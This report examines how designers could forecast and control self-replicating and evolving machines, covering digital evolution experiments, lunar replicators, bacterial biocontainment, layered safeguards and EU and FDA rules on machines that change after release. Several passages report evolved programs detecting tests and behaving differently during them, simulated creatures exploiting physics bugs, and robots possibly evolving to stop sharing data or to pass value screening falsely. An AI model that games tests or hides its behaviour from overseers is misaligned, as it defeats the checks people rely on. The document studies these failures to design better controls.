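*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simple model can predict the wrong outcome. Its simulation started with 16,384 random programs and repeatedly paired them. A program could reproduce by writing its own code over its partner's. Each program received 24 units of energy per round and spent one unit per instruction. It could also steal energy from its partner, but 20% of that energy was lost.

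A hand-written program can copy itself in 11 instructions. If each theft takes 16 units, the energy such a program gains or loses in a round is:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing became rare in the simulations. A designer would expect from the table that thieves would take over, because stealing brings in more energy whatever the partner does. But theft reduced the pair's total energy, which slowed the programs down and could stop a thief before it finished copying itself. The table omits this effect because it lists energy instead of offspring.

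The level of stealing was harder to predict than its decline. When Jha and colleagues varied how much each theft took, the average share of thieves in the population ranged from 7.5% to 31.3%, but it did not rise or fall steadily with the amount taken. The other programs also did harm, since they still reproduced by overwriting their partners.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave random programs more opportunities to reproduce if they could solve a mathematical task. In averages over 100 runs, the first successful programs used all 32 of their bytes for copying. Programs that copied themselves with one repeating instruction later replaced them, leaving room for code to solve the task. When the researchers removed that instruction, programs evolved a copying loop from a simpler one.

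The routes to solving a particular task were less regular. They varied less when the system copied programs automatically, and populations then also solved more of the difficult tasks. Fixing the copying method in advance therefore made this kind of evolution more predictable without making it less successful. A facility that builds every robot from its genotype also fixes the copying method in advance, but the experiment does not show that physical robots would respond the same way.

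As in Ofria's experiment, some programs behaved differently during tests. The researchers penalised programs that took many steps to solve the task. One input was usually above zero in the tests but always zero when programs met to reproduce, and in a minority of runs programs evolved to stop early only if that input was not zero.

### Forecasting by simulation and logging

Eiben and colleagues propose using simulations to forecast how a population of robots will evolve, so that people can intervene before harmful features spread. The robots would supply the data, since unlike animals they can record their sensor readings, actions, communications and internal processes. The facility that builds them could also keep every genotype and a complete family tree, and check each new genotype before building the robot it describes.

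Eiben and colleagues concede that predicting robot evolution in the real world is "currently beyond reach". Collecting and processing enough data would be difficult. For example, 1.6 million machines each recording one megabyte per second would produce about 138 million gigabytes a day. There may also be fundamental limits to predicting how evolving robots will interact in a changing and partly unknown environment.

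They argue that inexact forecasts can still be useful, as those of weather and epidemics are. Epidemics are the closer comparison because viruses also evolve. The physical laws that govern weather stay the same, while evolving robots change how they behave.

Running a simulation many times can reveal some unlikely outcomes. If an ability evolves in one population out of 12, simulating 35 populations gives a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But this works only if the ability can evolve in the simulation. A modeller of Lenski's experiment might reasonably have left out citrate as a food, since *E. coli* normally cannot use it in those conditions, and then no number of runs would have produced a population that fed on it.

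Simulations can also produce false alarms. Some of Sims's simulated swimmers moved at impossible speeds by exploiting errors in the physics calculations. Bartsev (2026) adds in *Functional symmetry and reproducibility of the evolutionary process* that complex models are hard to interpret because their results depend on so many parameters.

Logging does not require an accurate simulator, and Ofria's final solution shows that it can reveal what a separate test misses. But logging detects changes only after they have begun. Eiben and colleagues also warn that robots could evolve to stop sharing their data, and suggest fitting each robot with a mandatory recorder like those in aircraft. This would be easier to enforce if a facility installed the recorders than if the robots built their own offspring.

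### How far ahead can designers see?

*Interdisciplinary approaches to predicting evolutionary biology* describes a "prediction horizon" that depends on randomness and interactions. For replicators designed not to evolve, one such horizon is the time until a variant appears that reproduces faster than the original. Suppose one copy in 6,900 contains an error, as in the earlier example of copying without error correction, and one error in 116 speeds up reproduction, as in Hasegawa's tests. Designers could then expect about one faster variant in 800,000 copies.

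A population that triples every generation reaches about 800,000 copies, the point at which the first variant is expected, in its 13th generation. Making copying 1,000 times as accurate delays that variant by only six generations because the population grows so fast. In a population that stays at 1,000 machines and replaces each one once per generation, the same improvement delays the expected first variant from about generation 800 to generation 800,000.

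Different predictions have different horizons:

- *One machine.* Designers can predict a fixed machine's behaviour for as long as its hardware works and its inputs stay within the range they have analysed. For learners, they can predict performance on tasks with a clear best solution more reliably than individual habits, and they need to repeat their tests as learning continues.
- *The number of machines.* Exact forecasts become unreliable within several generations of free growth. An upper limit can hold for much longer, until the machines find a substitute for the resource that limits them.
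- *Later generations.* Average performance can be predictable for a long time in constant conditions, as it was over 20,000 generations in nine of Lenski's populations. Designers can sometimes anticipate general kinds of change, such as parasitism, but the evidence gives them no reliable way to predict when a particular new ability will appear.

Cancer researchers face a similar problem, because tumours evolve during treatment. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* recommends choosing carefully what to predict and how far ahead. When data are sparse, doctors may be able to predict only whether the disease will progress during the next cycle of therapy. Designers of evolving robots could likewise forecast one generation at a time and compare each forecast with their records before letting the robots reproduce again.

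## How can people stop or limit each kind of replicator?

A forecast is useful only if people can act on it, for example by stopping the next generation of machines. To do that, they have to withhold something a replicator needs in order to multiply or change, such as instructions, materials or a place to build.

The right control depends on the danger. Eiben and colleagues describe three dangers from evolving robots. The robots could multiply until they use up local energy, space or raw materials. They could evolve harmful ways of doing their assigned task, such as dismantling houses for stone. Or they could become so capable and dependable that they end up arranging people's lives, without physically hurting anyone. Cutting off materials prevents the first danger, but it doesn't change how existing robots behave.

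### Withholding instructions

In a broadcast architecture, people can stop replication by switching off the transmitter. Freitas and Merkle explain that this is safe because people can physically separate the replicator from the information it needs. They cite a similar experiment in cells, in which researchers cut production of one protein by 98% by blocking the molecules that carry its instructions.

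Controlling replicators by transmitting instructions to them works only if the machines cannot store what they receive. A machine with enough memory could record the instructions for building itself and replay them later without the transmitter. Freitas and Merkle describe constructors with no computing power or memory.

Broadcasting suits simple machines that all do the same thing with parts in known places. At a million bits per second, sending the 272 billion bits of NASA's factory description would take just over three days, regardless of how many factories receive it. A stream of elementary commands would take longer, because the transmitter would have to send every repeated command, while a stored program can use a loop.

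The main drawback is that the machines have to stay synchronized. Suppose building a copy takes a million commands and a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of getting each one wrong. Only about 37% of the machines would complete the sequence without a mistake. The rest would keep executing commands that no longer fit their situation, unless they reported the problem and the controller sent them separate instructions. An operator on Earth would have to wait at least 2.6 seconds to see the result of a command sent to the Moon.

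A machine that loses the signal halfway through a movement should also stop safely. Freitas and Merkle quote the rules of BattleBots, a televised robot contest, which require every robot to cut power to its motion system and weapons within one second of losing its signal.

A hijacker who took over the transmitter would control every machine and could do a lot of damage. The Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety principles for nanotechnology that Freitas and Merkle helped draft, recommend encrypting the transmitted instructions. For replicators that store their own description, the guidelines suggest encrypting it so that any copying error scrambles the whole description. Many ordinary encryption methods would not do this, because one wrong bit damages only a small block.

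### Withholding an ingredient

Replicators that store their instructions can still depend on people for materials. The Foresight Guidelines recommend making them depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" not found in any natural environment.

Ellery and Eiben plan two such dependencies for their lunar machines. The first is sodium chloride from Earth, which the machines would use mainly in the chemical reactions that extract and purify other materials. Without it, they could not make light sensors, clear glass, silicone or the aluminium-nickel-cobalt magnets for their motors, and they could not renew the molten salt from which they extract metals.

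The second is a group of metals that asteroids brought to the Moon: tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium. The machines would get these from a central supply at the lunar south pole. Without these metals, the machines could not make tool steel, the hot cathodes of vacuum tubes, or several magnetic materials. People could therefore stop replication from Earth by withholding salt, or on the Moon by closing the metal supply. Closing the metal supply works only if the machines at the site obey an order to stop, or if people can physically keep them out.

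These switches may not work immediately. If a depot already holds enough salt for the next generation when deliveries stop, Ellery and Eiben's population will still triple. Their chemistry also recycles much of the sodium and chlorine, so existing machines could continue to work for some time. A machine might also share its stock with its offspring, in which case both would have slower chemistry but could still build.

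A machine that could redesign its own parts might find substitutes. For example, Ellery and Eiben's list of materials includes cobalt ferrite magnets, which the machines could make without salt. Replacing the magnets would not solve the other shortages, but a machine that learns or evolves has more chances to find substitutes than one with a fixed design.

Supplying the ingredient also becomes harder as the population grows. If each machine needs one kilogram of salt, 1.6 million machines need about 1,600 tonnes, or 16 times the mass of NASA's seed. Two thirds of that is for the last generation, so if that generation takes a year, the depots must supply a new machine about every 30 seconds. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that central supply hubs would become bottlenecks and that the salt switch would not work on Mars.

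### Bacteria that depend on people

Biologists have tested this kind of control on microbes. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a 2018 review of such safeguards, dates the first safety strain to 1977.

That strain of *Escherichia coli* could grow only if people supplied two nutrients, one for its cell walls and one for its DNA. Biologists judge such a safeguard by its *escape frequency*, the share of cells that grow without the supplied nutrients. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) recommends a maximum of one in 100 million, according to *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* (2023). A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so it could contain 10,000 such cells and still meet this standard.

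Cells can often find natural nutrients in their surroundings. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, therefore made *E. coli* depend on bipA, an amino acid that does not occur in nature:

- They started with a strain in which one three-letter "word" of the genetic code was free, and gave it the meaning "insert bipA here".
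- Software searched 13,564 positions inside 112 essential proteins for places where bipA would fit but natural amino acids would fit badly.
- The team rebuilt essential enzymes around bipA. Without it, these enzymes fold badly and the cell cannot grow.

For comparison, the team made a strain that needed the cell-wall nutrient from the 1977 design. About nine cells in a billion escaped. Making the strain need the DNA nutrient as well barely changed this rate. These bacteria also grew in a medium containing the remains of dead bacteria, whereas those that needed bipA did not.

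A strain with two redesigned enzymes did much better, but a few slow-growing colonies appeared after four to seven days. All three that the team sequenced had mutations disrupting Lon, an enzyme that destroys badly folded proteins. Without Lon, enough of the faulty enzymes survived to keep the cells alive, so a single mutation defeated both safeguards. Mandell and colleagues then modified the cells so that they were less likely to insert a natural amino acid in place of bipA. They found no escapees in 14 days, in a test that could have detected one in about 450 billion cells.

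Other safeguards make cells depend on a particular chemical. The bacteria in *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* (2015) contain a poison and make the antidote only when people supply a synthetic amino acid. *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* (2020) describes a strain of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* that needs a synthetic amino acid to grow. Hoffmann and Cai (2024), in *Engineering stringent genetic biocontainment of yeast with a protein stability switch*, made essential yeast proteins unstable unless the hormone estradiol was present. Gonzalez-Lopez, Overly and colleagues (2026), in *A modular toolkit for theophylline-dependent synthetic auxotrophs via riboswitch-gated essential genes*, looked for a cheaper method. They put a switch in front of a single essential gene so that the cell could use it only when the drug theophylline was present.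 The switch gave strict control of 18 of the 29 genes they tried, and making a new strain takes less than a week.

| Work | Safeguard | Escape frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mandell and colleagues | Natural nutrients | About 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mandell and colleagues | Synthetic amino acid, best strains | None found; limit 2.2 × 10⁻¹² |
| *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* | Poison with a controlled antidote | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per cell division |
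| *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* | Synthetic amino acid | Below 3.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hoffmann and Cai | Estradiol, best strain | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues | Theophylline, one gene | About 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, mostly at the detection limit |

Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues explain why poisons are a weak safeguard. A cell with a poison switch lives unless the poison is triggered, so any mutation that breaks the switch helps it survive. If a cell instead dies without a supplied ingredient, breaking more of its parts will not usually save it. *Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* (2026) adds that if one gene controls the killing mechanism, some cells will almost certainly escape it in populations large enough for field use.

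Mandell and colleagues call the laboratory escape frequency "necessary but insufficient" for judging a safeguard, since bacteria outside the laboratory may find nutrients or acquire genes from other bacteria. In *A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains* (2026), Durán-Viseras, Cha and colleagues tested a bipA-dependent strain in three tanks of river water. The number of living engineered cells fell about 1,700-fold in five days, and the team detected no transfer of the redesigned genes to river bacteria. A few colonies still grew on the last day, but the team did not keep them, so it is unknown whether they were survivors, escapees or ordinary river bacteria. The tanks held about seven billion engineered cells in total, too few to detect an escape frequency of one in 450 billion.

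### What does not carry over to machines

Withholding an element is in one way a stronger control than withholding an amino acid. A bacterium may be able to use a natural amino acid in place of a synthetic one, but no chemical process can make chlorine from other elements. The total amount of salt would therefore limit the number of machines that need its chlorine.

However, machines could recover salt from wrecked ones, so it resembles the natural nutrients in Mandell and colleagues' experiment. The population could then replace its losses and keep evolving long after deliveries stopped. Ellery and Eiben want their lunar industry to recycle materials efficiently, which would make this salvage easier.

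Escaped machines on the Moon would also have no natural competitors. When Mandell and colleagues mixed escapees from their two-enzyme strain with ordinary *E. coli*, the escapees initially outnumbered the ordinary bacteria a hundredfold but lost their majority within eight hours. A lunar machine that escaped its dependence on salt could spread even if it reproduced very slowly.

Finally, engineers cannot test enough machines to show that escapes are very rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one machine in 100 million escapes, they would have to test about 300 million without seeing one escape. A biologist can test that many bacteria on a few plates. Engineers would have to rely on analysing the design, which could miss ways of escaping, since bacteria have repeatedly escaped in ways that their designers had to discover by experiment.

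### Centralised reproduction

People can also keep control of the equipment that builds new machines. Eiben and colleagues make this their first measure for controlling robots that evolve. If robots can come only from one or a few reproduction centres, people can count them, limit how many are built each day and test each one before release. They can also stop evolution by shutting the centres down.

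Ellery and Eiben consider the same control for the Moon but reject full centralisation as impractical because it removes most of the benefit of self-replication. A central factory that makes 1,000 machines a year would take almost 1,600 years to make 1.6 million, while their replicators would need only 13 generations. If the factory built more factories, those would also be replicators that people had to control.

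Eiben co-wrote both papers, and the difference comes mainly from the machines' purposes. The lunar project needs enormous numbers of machines with the same design. Evolving robots can be useful in much smaller numbers, and since each may differ from its parents, people have more reason to inspect each one before release.

Shutting a centre does not stop robots that have already left. Eiben and colleagues also consider it conceivable, though very unlikely, that robots could find a way to reproduce elsewhere, so they suggest controlling a necessary ingredient as a backup. An operator might become fond of the robots if they evolved big eyes or appealing sounds, and might then give them extra energy, let them reproduce or refuse to shut the centre down. Some people might also see shutting it down as killing a form of life.

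### Counting generations

A replicator could carry a counter that eventually stops it from reproducing. Ellery and Eiben compare this to the *Hayflick limit*, the maximum of about 50 times that a normal human cell can divide. The ends of the cell's chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten with each division until the cell stops dividing.

The counter has to limit the parent as well as the offspring. Suppose the first machine's counter starts at 13 and each offspring starts one lower than its parent. A parent whose own counter never changes can keep producing offspring forever. If the parent's counter also drops by one each time it makes two offspring, the population can never exceed 3¹³, or about 1.6 million.

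A preset limit on replication suits fixed designs whose makers know how many machines they want. It needs no signal from Earth, but people cannot easily extend it if they need more machines. The Foresight Guidelines suggest a termination date instead, which could stop machines from working as well as from copying themselves. Every machine would then need a reliable clock.

A copying error could disable the counter, and a machine with a broken counter would keep reproducing after all the others had stopped. If the counter and the circuit that enforces it take up 1,000 bits of the description, and the error rate is 10⁻⁹ per bit, building 1.6 million machines would produce about 1.6 errors in that part. Many such errors would not disable the limit, but a single one that did would be enough to let a machine keep reproducing. Ellery and Eiben therefore suggest storing several copies of safety-critical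 functions like this one and taking a majority vote among them.

One biological precedent is the "terminator" system, which researchers developed to stop genetically modified crops from spreading their genes. Freitas and Merkle report that such systems had only limited success.

### Limiting learning and communication

Fixing a machine's weights prevents it from learning. This suits machines that do a known job in known surroundings. But the machines cannot adapt, so Ellery and Eiben still have to find a way to adjust printed circuits for manufacturing errors. Fixed weights also do not limit the number of machines, since a machine that never learns can still copy itself.

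Ellery and Eiben would also let machines receive messages but not send them to each other, so that they could not combine their computing power. This would also stop one machine from passing a learned habit to the rest by radio. Machines might still influence each other, for example by moving objects or leaving tracks.

If the machines could not transmit at all, they also could not report faults, failed checksums or the state of their generation counters to people. That would conflict with Eiben and colleagues' proposal to monitor robots in detail, and with the Foresight Guidelines, which call for replicators to leave records that people can audit. As a compromise, each machine could store its records for people to read when it collects salt or metals. Alternatively, it could transmit only to people, if designers could ensure that other machines could not receive the signal.

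### Built-in values

For robots that choose their own actions, designers could try to build in goals that keep them safe. Eiben and colleagues take this idea, called *value loading*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, designers could give robots no motivation to reproduce outside the centre.

In an evolving population, a mutation could remove such a value, and robots without it might leave more offspring. Eiben and colleagues therefore propose screening each newborn before it leaves the centre. They also call for new ways to combine fixed values with features that can change.

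Suppose one in 1,000 newly built robots has lost the value, and screening catches 99% of these. One robot in 100,000 would then leave the centre without it. A centre that builds 1,000 robots a year would release about one such robot per century, but a population of 1.6 million would include about 16 of them.

The real rate could be much worse, because screening favours robots that pass the test whether or not they have the value. In Charles Ofria's digital world, organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating only during it. A robot that learns could also pass at birth and change later, so it would need checks throughout its life.

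### Combining the controls

Ellery and Eiben think that some evolutionary change is inevitable in a growing population, so they consider it prudent to combine several controls. They take the idea from the Royal Navy, which learned in the Falklands War to protect its ships with layers of defence, from fighter aircraft to short-range guns. Their layers are:

- *Copying.* Spare copies of the description and error-correcting codes slow down evolution.
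- *Behaviour.* The machines have fixed weights and can only receive messages.
- *Materials.* People can withhold salt from Earth or close the metal supply on the Moon.
- *Production.* Full centralisation is the most drastic layer, and the one they consider impractical.

They consider the error-correcting codes and the two material switches central to the scheme because these let the machines keep replicating until people decide to stop them.

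If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three will fail only one time in a million. Freitas and Merkle argue that designers can make malfunctions as unlikely as they like by adding safeguards. But Mandell and colleagues' bacteria show that failures may not be independent. Making the bacteria depend on a second natural nutrient made almost no difference, and one mutation in Lon overcame the safeguards provided by two redesigned enzymes.

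The lunar scheme has similar weak points. A badly damaged copier could make more errors than the codes can correct, and some of those errors could affect the circuits that keep the weights fixed. The machines could also get both salt and metals by salvaging wrecks. The strongest combinations therefore use layers that fail for different reasons, such as a code inside the machine and a supply that people control from outside.

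### Is partial control worse than none?

Ellery and Eiben also consider allowing machines to learn or evolve within limits. Designers could give a neural network some built-in knowledge that guides what it learns. They could also guide evolution with a detailed *fitness function*, the rule that scores each design. Ellery and a colleague used this method to evolve the chassis of a planetary rover in software, scoring each design by the pulling force it would have on the ground.

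They doubt that such guidance can give people full control, and write that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion. Partial control could be more dangerous if people trust it and therefore take more risks. For example, if a safeguard halves each machine's chance of causing an accident, but people release ten times as many machines because of it, they should expect five times as many accidents.

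However, if people release the same number of machines, the safeguard halves the number of accidents. Taken literally, the remark would also count against Ellery and Eiben's own scheme, because they concede that their codes may only slow evolution. The danger of partial control comes from not knowing how often it fails. The NIH standard for bacteria addresses this by requiring a measured failure rate.

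Designers can also firmly control one aspect of behaviour while leaving another open. A robot could learn the best route across a site while a separate, fixed circuit cuts power to its motors above a certain speed. Its route would be unpredictable, but its speed would be limited as long as the circuit worked.

Evolution is harder to guide when machines reproduce by themselves. In the rover experiment, software decided which designs had offspring, but among free replicators, the machines that make the most copies become common, regardless of how their designers would score them. Ellery and Eiben leave open how to build a fitness function into a self-replicator. Guiding evolution is easier in a reproduction centre, where people or their software choose the parents.

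### Matching controls to designs

In the table, a fixed design stores its instructions and is meant neither to learn nor to evolve.

| Control | Fixed design | Broadcast design | Learning design | Evolving design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast instructions | Would replace the stored instructions | Main control | Poor fit, because learning needs memory in the machine | Possible if the controller stores and varies the designs |
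| Scarce ingredient | Good fit if stocks are small | Useful backup if someone hijacks the signal | Weaker, because machines may learn to use substitutes | Weaker, because selection favours machines that need less of it |
| Centralised reproduction | Effective, but gives up exponential growth | Effective, but gives up exponential growth | Allows tests at birth, but not of later learning | Main control |
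| Generation counter | Good fit if copying is accurate | Little need, because the controller can count | Works if learning cannot alter the counter | Weak unless a centre checks it, because selection favours broken counters |
| Fixed weights | Good fit, apart from adjusting new circuits | Little need, because decisions come from outside | Rules out learning through weight changes | Prevents lifetime learning, but weights can still evolve |
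| Receive-only communication | Possible, but people lose fault reports | Possible if the controller needs no feedback | Limits sharing, but hides what machines have learned | Hides changes unless people inspect the machines |
| Built-in values with checks | Check the design once and each machine for defects | Little need if machines make no decisions | Needs repeated checks throughout life | Needs a check of every newborn, with tests that change |

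## Who is responsible when machines change after release?

Safeguards work only if someone has a duty to install them, test them and use them in time. For ordinary machines, most of this duty falls on the manufacturer, who must show that a design is safe before selling it. That arrangement relies on the machine changing little after it is sold.

### Why approval suits a fixed design

A manufacturer who sells 10,000 identical machines can have the design examined once. The examiner studies the plans, tests one machine and issues a certificate, and the manufacturer then only has to show that the other machines match the one tested. If a machine injures someone, investigators can identify the person or company at fault by checking whether the design was faulty, the factory departed from it or the user ignored the instructions.

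If the machines learn, the certificate describes only how they behaved at the start. If they evolve, each new robot may have a body that nobody has examined. One examiner who spent a week on each design would need about 192 years to examine 10,000 designs. Regulators already face a milder version of this problem with medical software. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* explains that the regulatory systems it compares were built for products with fixed performance, not for AI that keeps changing after approval.

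Learning also makes it harder to say who made a change. A workshop that fits a more powerful motor to a saw is responsible for that motor. But when a saw learns a dangerous way of cutting, neither the manufacturer, who wrote the learning program, nor the owner, who picked the wood, chose that way of cutting.

### Designing the process that designs the robot

Eiben and colleagues call the evolution of robots *second-order engineering*. People design an evolutionary process that produces the robot, rather than designing the robot directly as in first-order engineering. Engineers then have to turn safety requirements into rules for that process. For example, to avoid sharp edges, they have to make the software reject any genotype that would produce them.

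Eiben and colleagues warn that this may create a *responsibility gap*, a serious risk of harm with no obvious person to hold responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described such a gap for learning machines in 2004. The argument starts from the common view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it. The designers of evolving robots choose the genetic code and the rules for mutating and mixing genotypes, but the robots that emerge several generations later also depend on chance and on the surroundings. Eiben and colleagues therefore find it unclear how far the designers are responsible for them.

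Responsibility can mean deserving blame after an accident or having a duty to prevent one. Eiben and colleagues stress that the duty matters too, because nobody can control the process effectively unless particular people take responsibility for parts of it.

They look for an answer in the work of the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who set two conditions for meaningful human control:

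- *Tracking.* The system behaves in line with human interests.
- *Tracing.* People can trace its behaviour back to at least one person who understands how the process works and why it matters morally.

Eiben and colleagues think that reproduction centres and forecasts would largely meet the tracking condition, since people could watch what evolves and stop it. The tracing condition is harder to meet because nobody yet understands robot evolution well enough.

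One could also reply that people can be responsible for a risk even if they cannot predict the result. Whoever starts an evolutionary process decides whether to run it, where it runs and how many robots it may produce. Many legal systems similarly make animal keepers pay for some kinds of harm, even if they could not have foreseen what the animal would do. Such rules determine who pays, but they do not show that the keeper deserves blame.

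A reproduction centre makes responsibility easier to assign, because a named person could approve each genotype before the centre builds the robot. Approval would offer little protection if that person could not tell which genotypes were dangerous. If robots built their own offspring, nobody could approve each genotype beforehand, so responsibility would have to rest with whoever decided to release the first robots.

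### Guidelines written for replicators

The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, began drafting rules for molecular replicators after a workshop in 1999, long before anyone could build them. The main rule in its guidelines is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers can use artificial fuels, encryption and termination dates to meet this rule. The guidelines also discourage evolution within self-replicating manufacturing systems, and recommend that developers make replicators traceable and limit how far they can spread.

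A version from 2006 includes scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments can rate their own compliance, but the guidelines are voluntary and create no legal duty. Their main rule also leaves room for argument about what counts as a controlled environment. Ellery and Eiben's machines would replicate on the open surface of the Moon, but the designers could say that people control this environment by controlling the supply of salt.

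In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Eric Drexler argued that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Early proposals for nanotechnology, including Drexler's, had relied on tiny machines that copy themselves. Phoenix and Drexler instead proposed *nanofactories*, with molecular machinery fixed in place. Such a factory could not move, live off natural resources or change through gradual mutation.

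Production could still grow exponentially, because one factory could make the parts for another. But people would have to supply each factory with prepared chemicals, power and instructions. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that governments can and should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. They considered weapons made with nanotechnology a more serious problem, since these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

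Nanofactories would also make responsibility clearer, because a second factory would exist only if someone ordered it. This argument is strongest where people are present to supply the factories. Engineers want replicators on the Moon because the machines could rely on local resources, so banning that ability would be a much greater drawback there.

### Machines with "self-evolving behaviour"

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), treats some learning machines differently from fixed ones. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. It uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" for systems based on machine learning, which need not evolve in the biological sense.

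The regulation most clearly treats learning software differently in its rules on safety functions, such as stopping a saw when a hand comes near. An independent body must assess any system with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. The European Union explains in the preamble that this requirement does not extend to software that cannot learn or evolve. It argues that learning systems may be riskier because they depend on data, are hard to understand, act autonomously and connect to other systems.

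A robot can therefore learn how to do its job without triggering this requirement, as long as a system that doesn't learn keeps it safe. For example, a robot could learn its route while a fixed circuit limits its speed.

Other rules apply to the machine as a whole:

- Before sale, the manufacturer must assess hazards that are foreseeable as part of the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
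- The control system must keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer must prevent the machine and its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could be hazardous, including while the machine is learning.
- People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times to keep it safe.
- A self-evolving machine must allow the recording of data on decisions by its safety software, and the data must remain available for a year.

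Most of these rules limit what a machine may do without listing what it may learn. This suits machines that learn, because the manufacturer can set limits without predicting every behavior that might develop within those limits.

The duty to assess hazards is weaker, because it covers only foreseeable ones. The regulation does require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new guards that affect the safety control system or new measures to keep the machine stable and strong. The person who makes the modification must carry out the assessment, but there is no such person if a machine modifies itself.

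The ban on hazardous changes during learning partly closes this gap. If a machine teaches itself something dangerous, one can argue that it never complied with the regulation and that the manufacturer is responsible. But most safety requirements apply only under conditions the manufacturer foresaw or in foreseeable abnormal situations, so the manufacturer could answer that nobody could have foreseen the situation.

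The regulation also partly settles who counts as the manufacturer of a replicator's offspring. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use, so a company whose machines build more machines for it would probably count as the manufacturer of all of them. Exact copies could share most of their safety documents, but evolved robots with different bodies might each need their own risk assessment. Machines made specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories are exempt, and this exemption probably covers many experiments in robot evolution.

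### Changes planned in advance

Regulators can also approve a change before it happens. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems as ones that may show "adaptiveness after deployment", which includes learning during use. A system that the Act classifies as high-risk needs a new assessment if it changes substantially. For systems that continue to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment.

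An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 changed how the Act applies to machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that without the amendment, manufacturers might have had to assess the same safety system under two laws. The main requirements for high-risk AI in machines will become part of the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028.

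*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* lists the parts of the AI Act that the new rules must reflect, including the technical requirements for high-risk systems and the articles on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list omits Article 43, which contains the exception for predetermined changes. Unless the Commission adds something similar, machines will be subject to the Machinery Regulation's own test of whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change.

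For other high-risk AI, the requirements begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The European Union also clarified that if a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to keep designs fixed.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approves planned changes through *predetermined change control plans*. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

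Suppose a program looks for fractures in X-ray images. Its manufacturer could plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, test it on 2,000 images not used in training, and release the new version only if it misses no more fractures than the old one. The FDA can judge this plan in advance because it specifies both the change and the test.

Plans of this kind could work for a robot that adjusts its grip or steering, but they are less suitable for open-ended evolution. A plan for Lenski's bacteria could have allowed for gradual gains in fitness, but probably would not have mentioned the ability to feed on citrate. A regulator could instead approve any change that keeps a machine within tested limits, much as the Machinery Regulation confines a machine to its task and movement space.

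### Who pays for harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. This avoids part of the responsibility gap, because a manufacturer can be liable without deserving blame.

When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist at the time of sale, but not if the defect comes from software still under their control.

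Another defence could matter more for evolving machines. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Individual countries may remove this defence. The designer of an evolutionary process might say that nobody could have discovered a fault that arose ten generations later. An injured person could reply that the defect was the machines' ability to develop such faults, and that the designer knew about this ability from the start.

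A manufacturer is not liable for a product that it never put on the market or into service, and it could use this defence for a machine that a replicator built without permission. The injured person would then have to argue that the original machine was defective because it could make uncontrolled copies. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale. A population that started with one machine and tripled every year would have 59,049 machines by then, and claims based on the first machine's defect would usually be too late.

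The directive also limits compensation to individual people, for harm such as injury and damage to private property. It would not cover the general loss if replicators used up a region's raw materials.

### Do any of these laws address self-replication?

None of these laws has a specific rule for machines that build copies of themselves. The AI Act comes closest, but only for software. It requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves as one risk to consider.

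| Rules | When they apply | How they treat change after release | Self-replicating machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight guidelines | Voluntary | Discourage evolution | Main subject |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Manufacturers must assess foreseeable changes and prevent hazardous ones | No specific rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Substantial changes need a new assessment, unless the provider planned them | No specific rule |
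| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold or first used after 9 December 2026 | Courts consider the ability to learn when judging defects | No specific rule |
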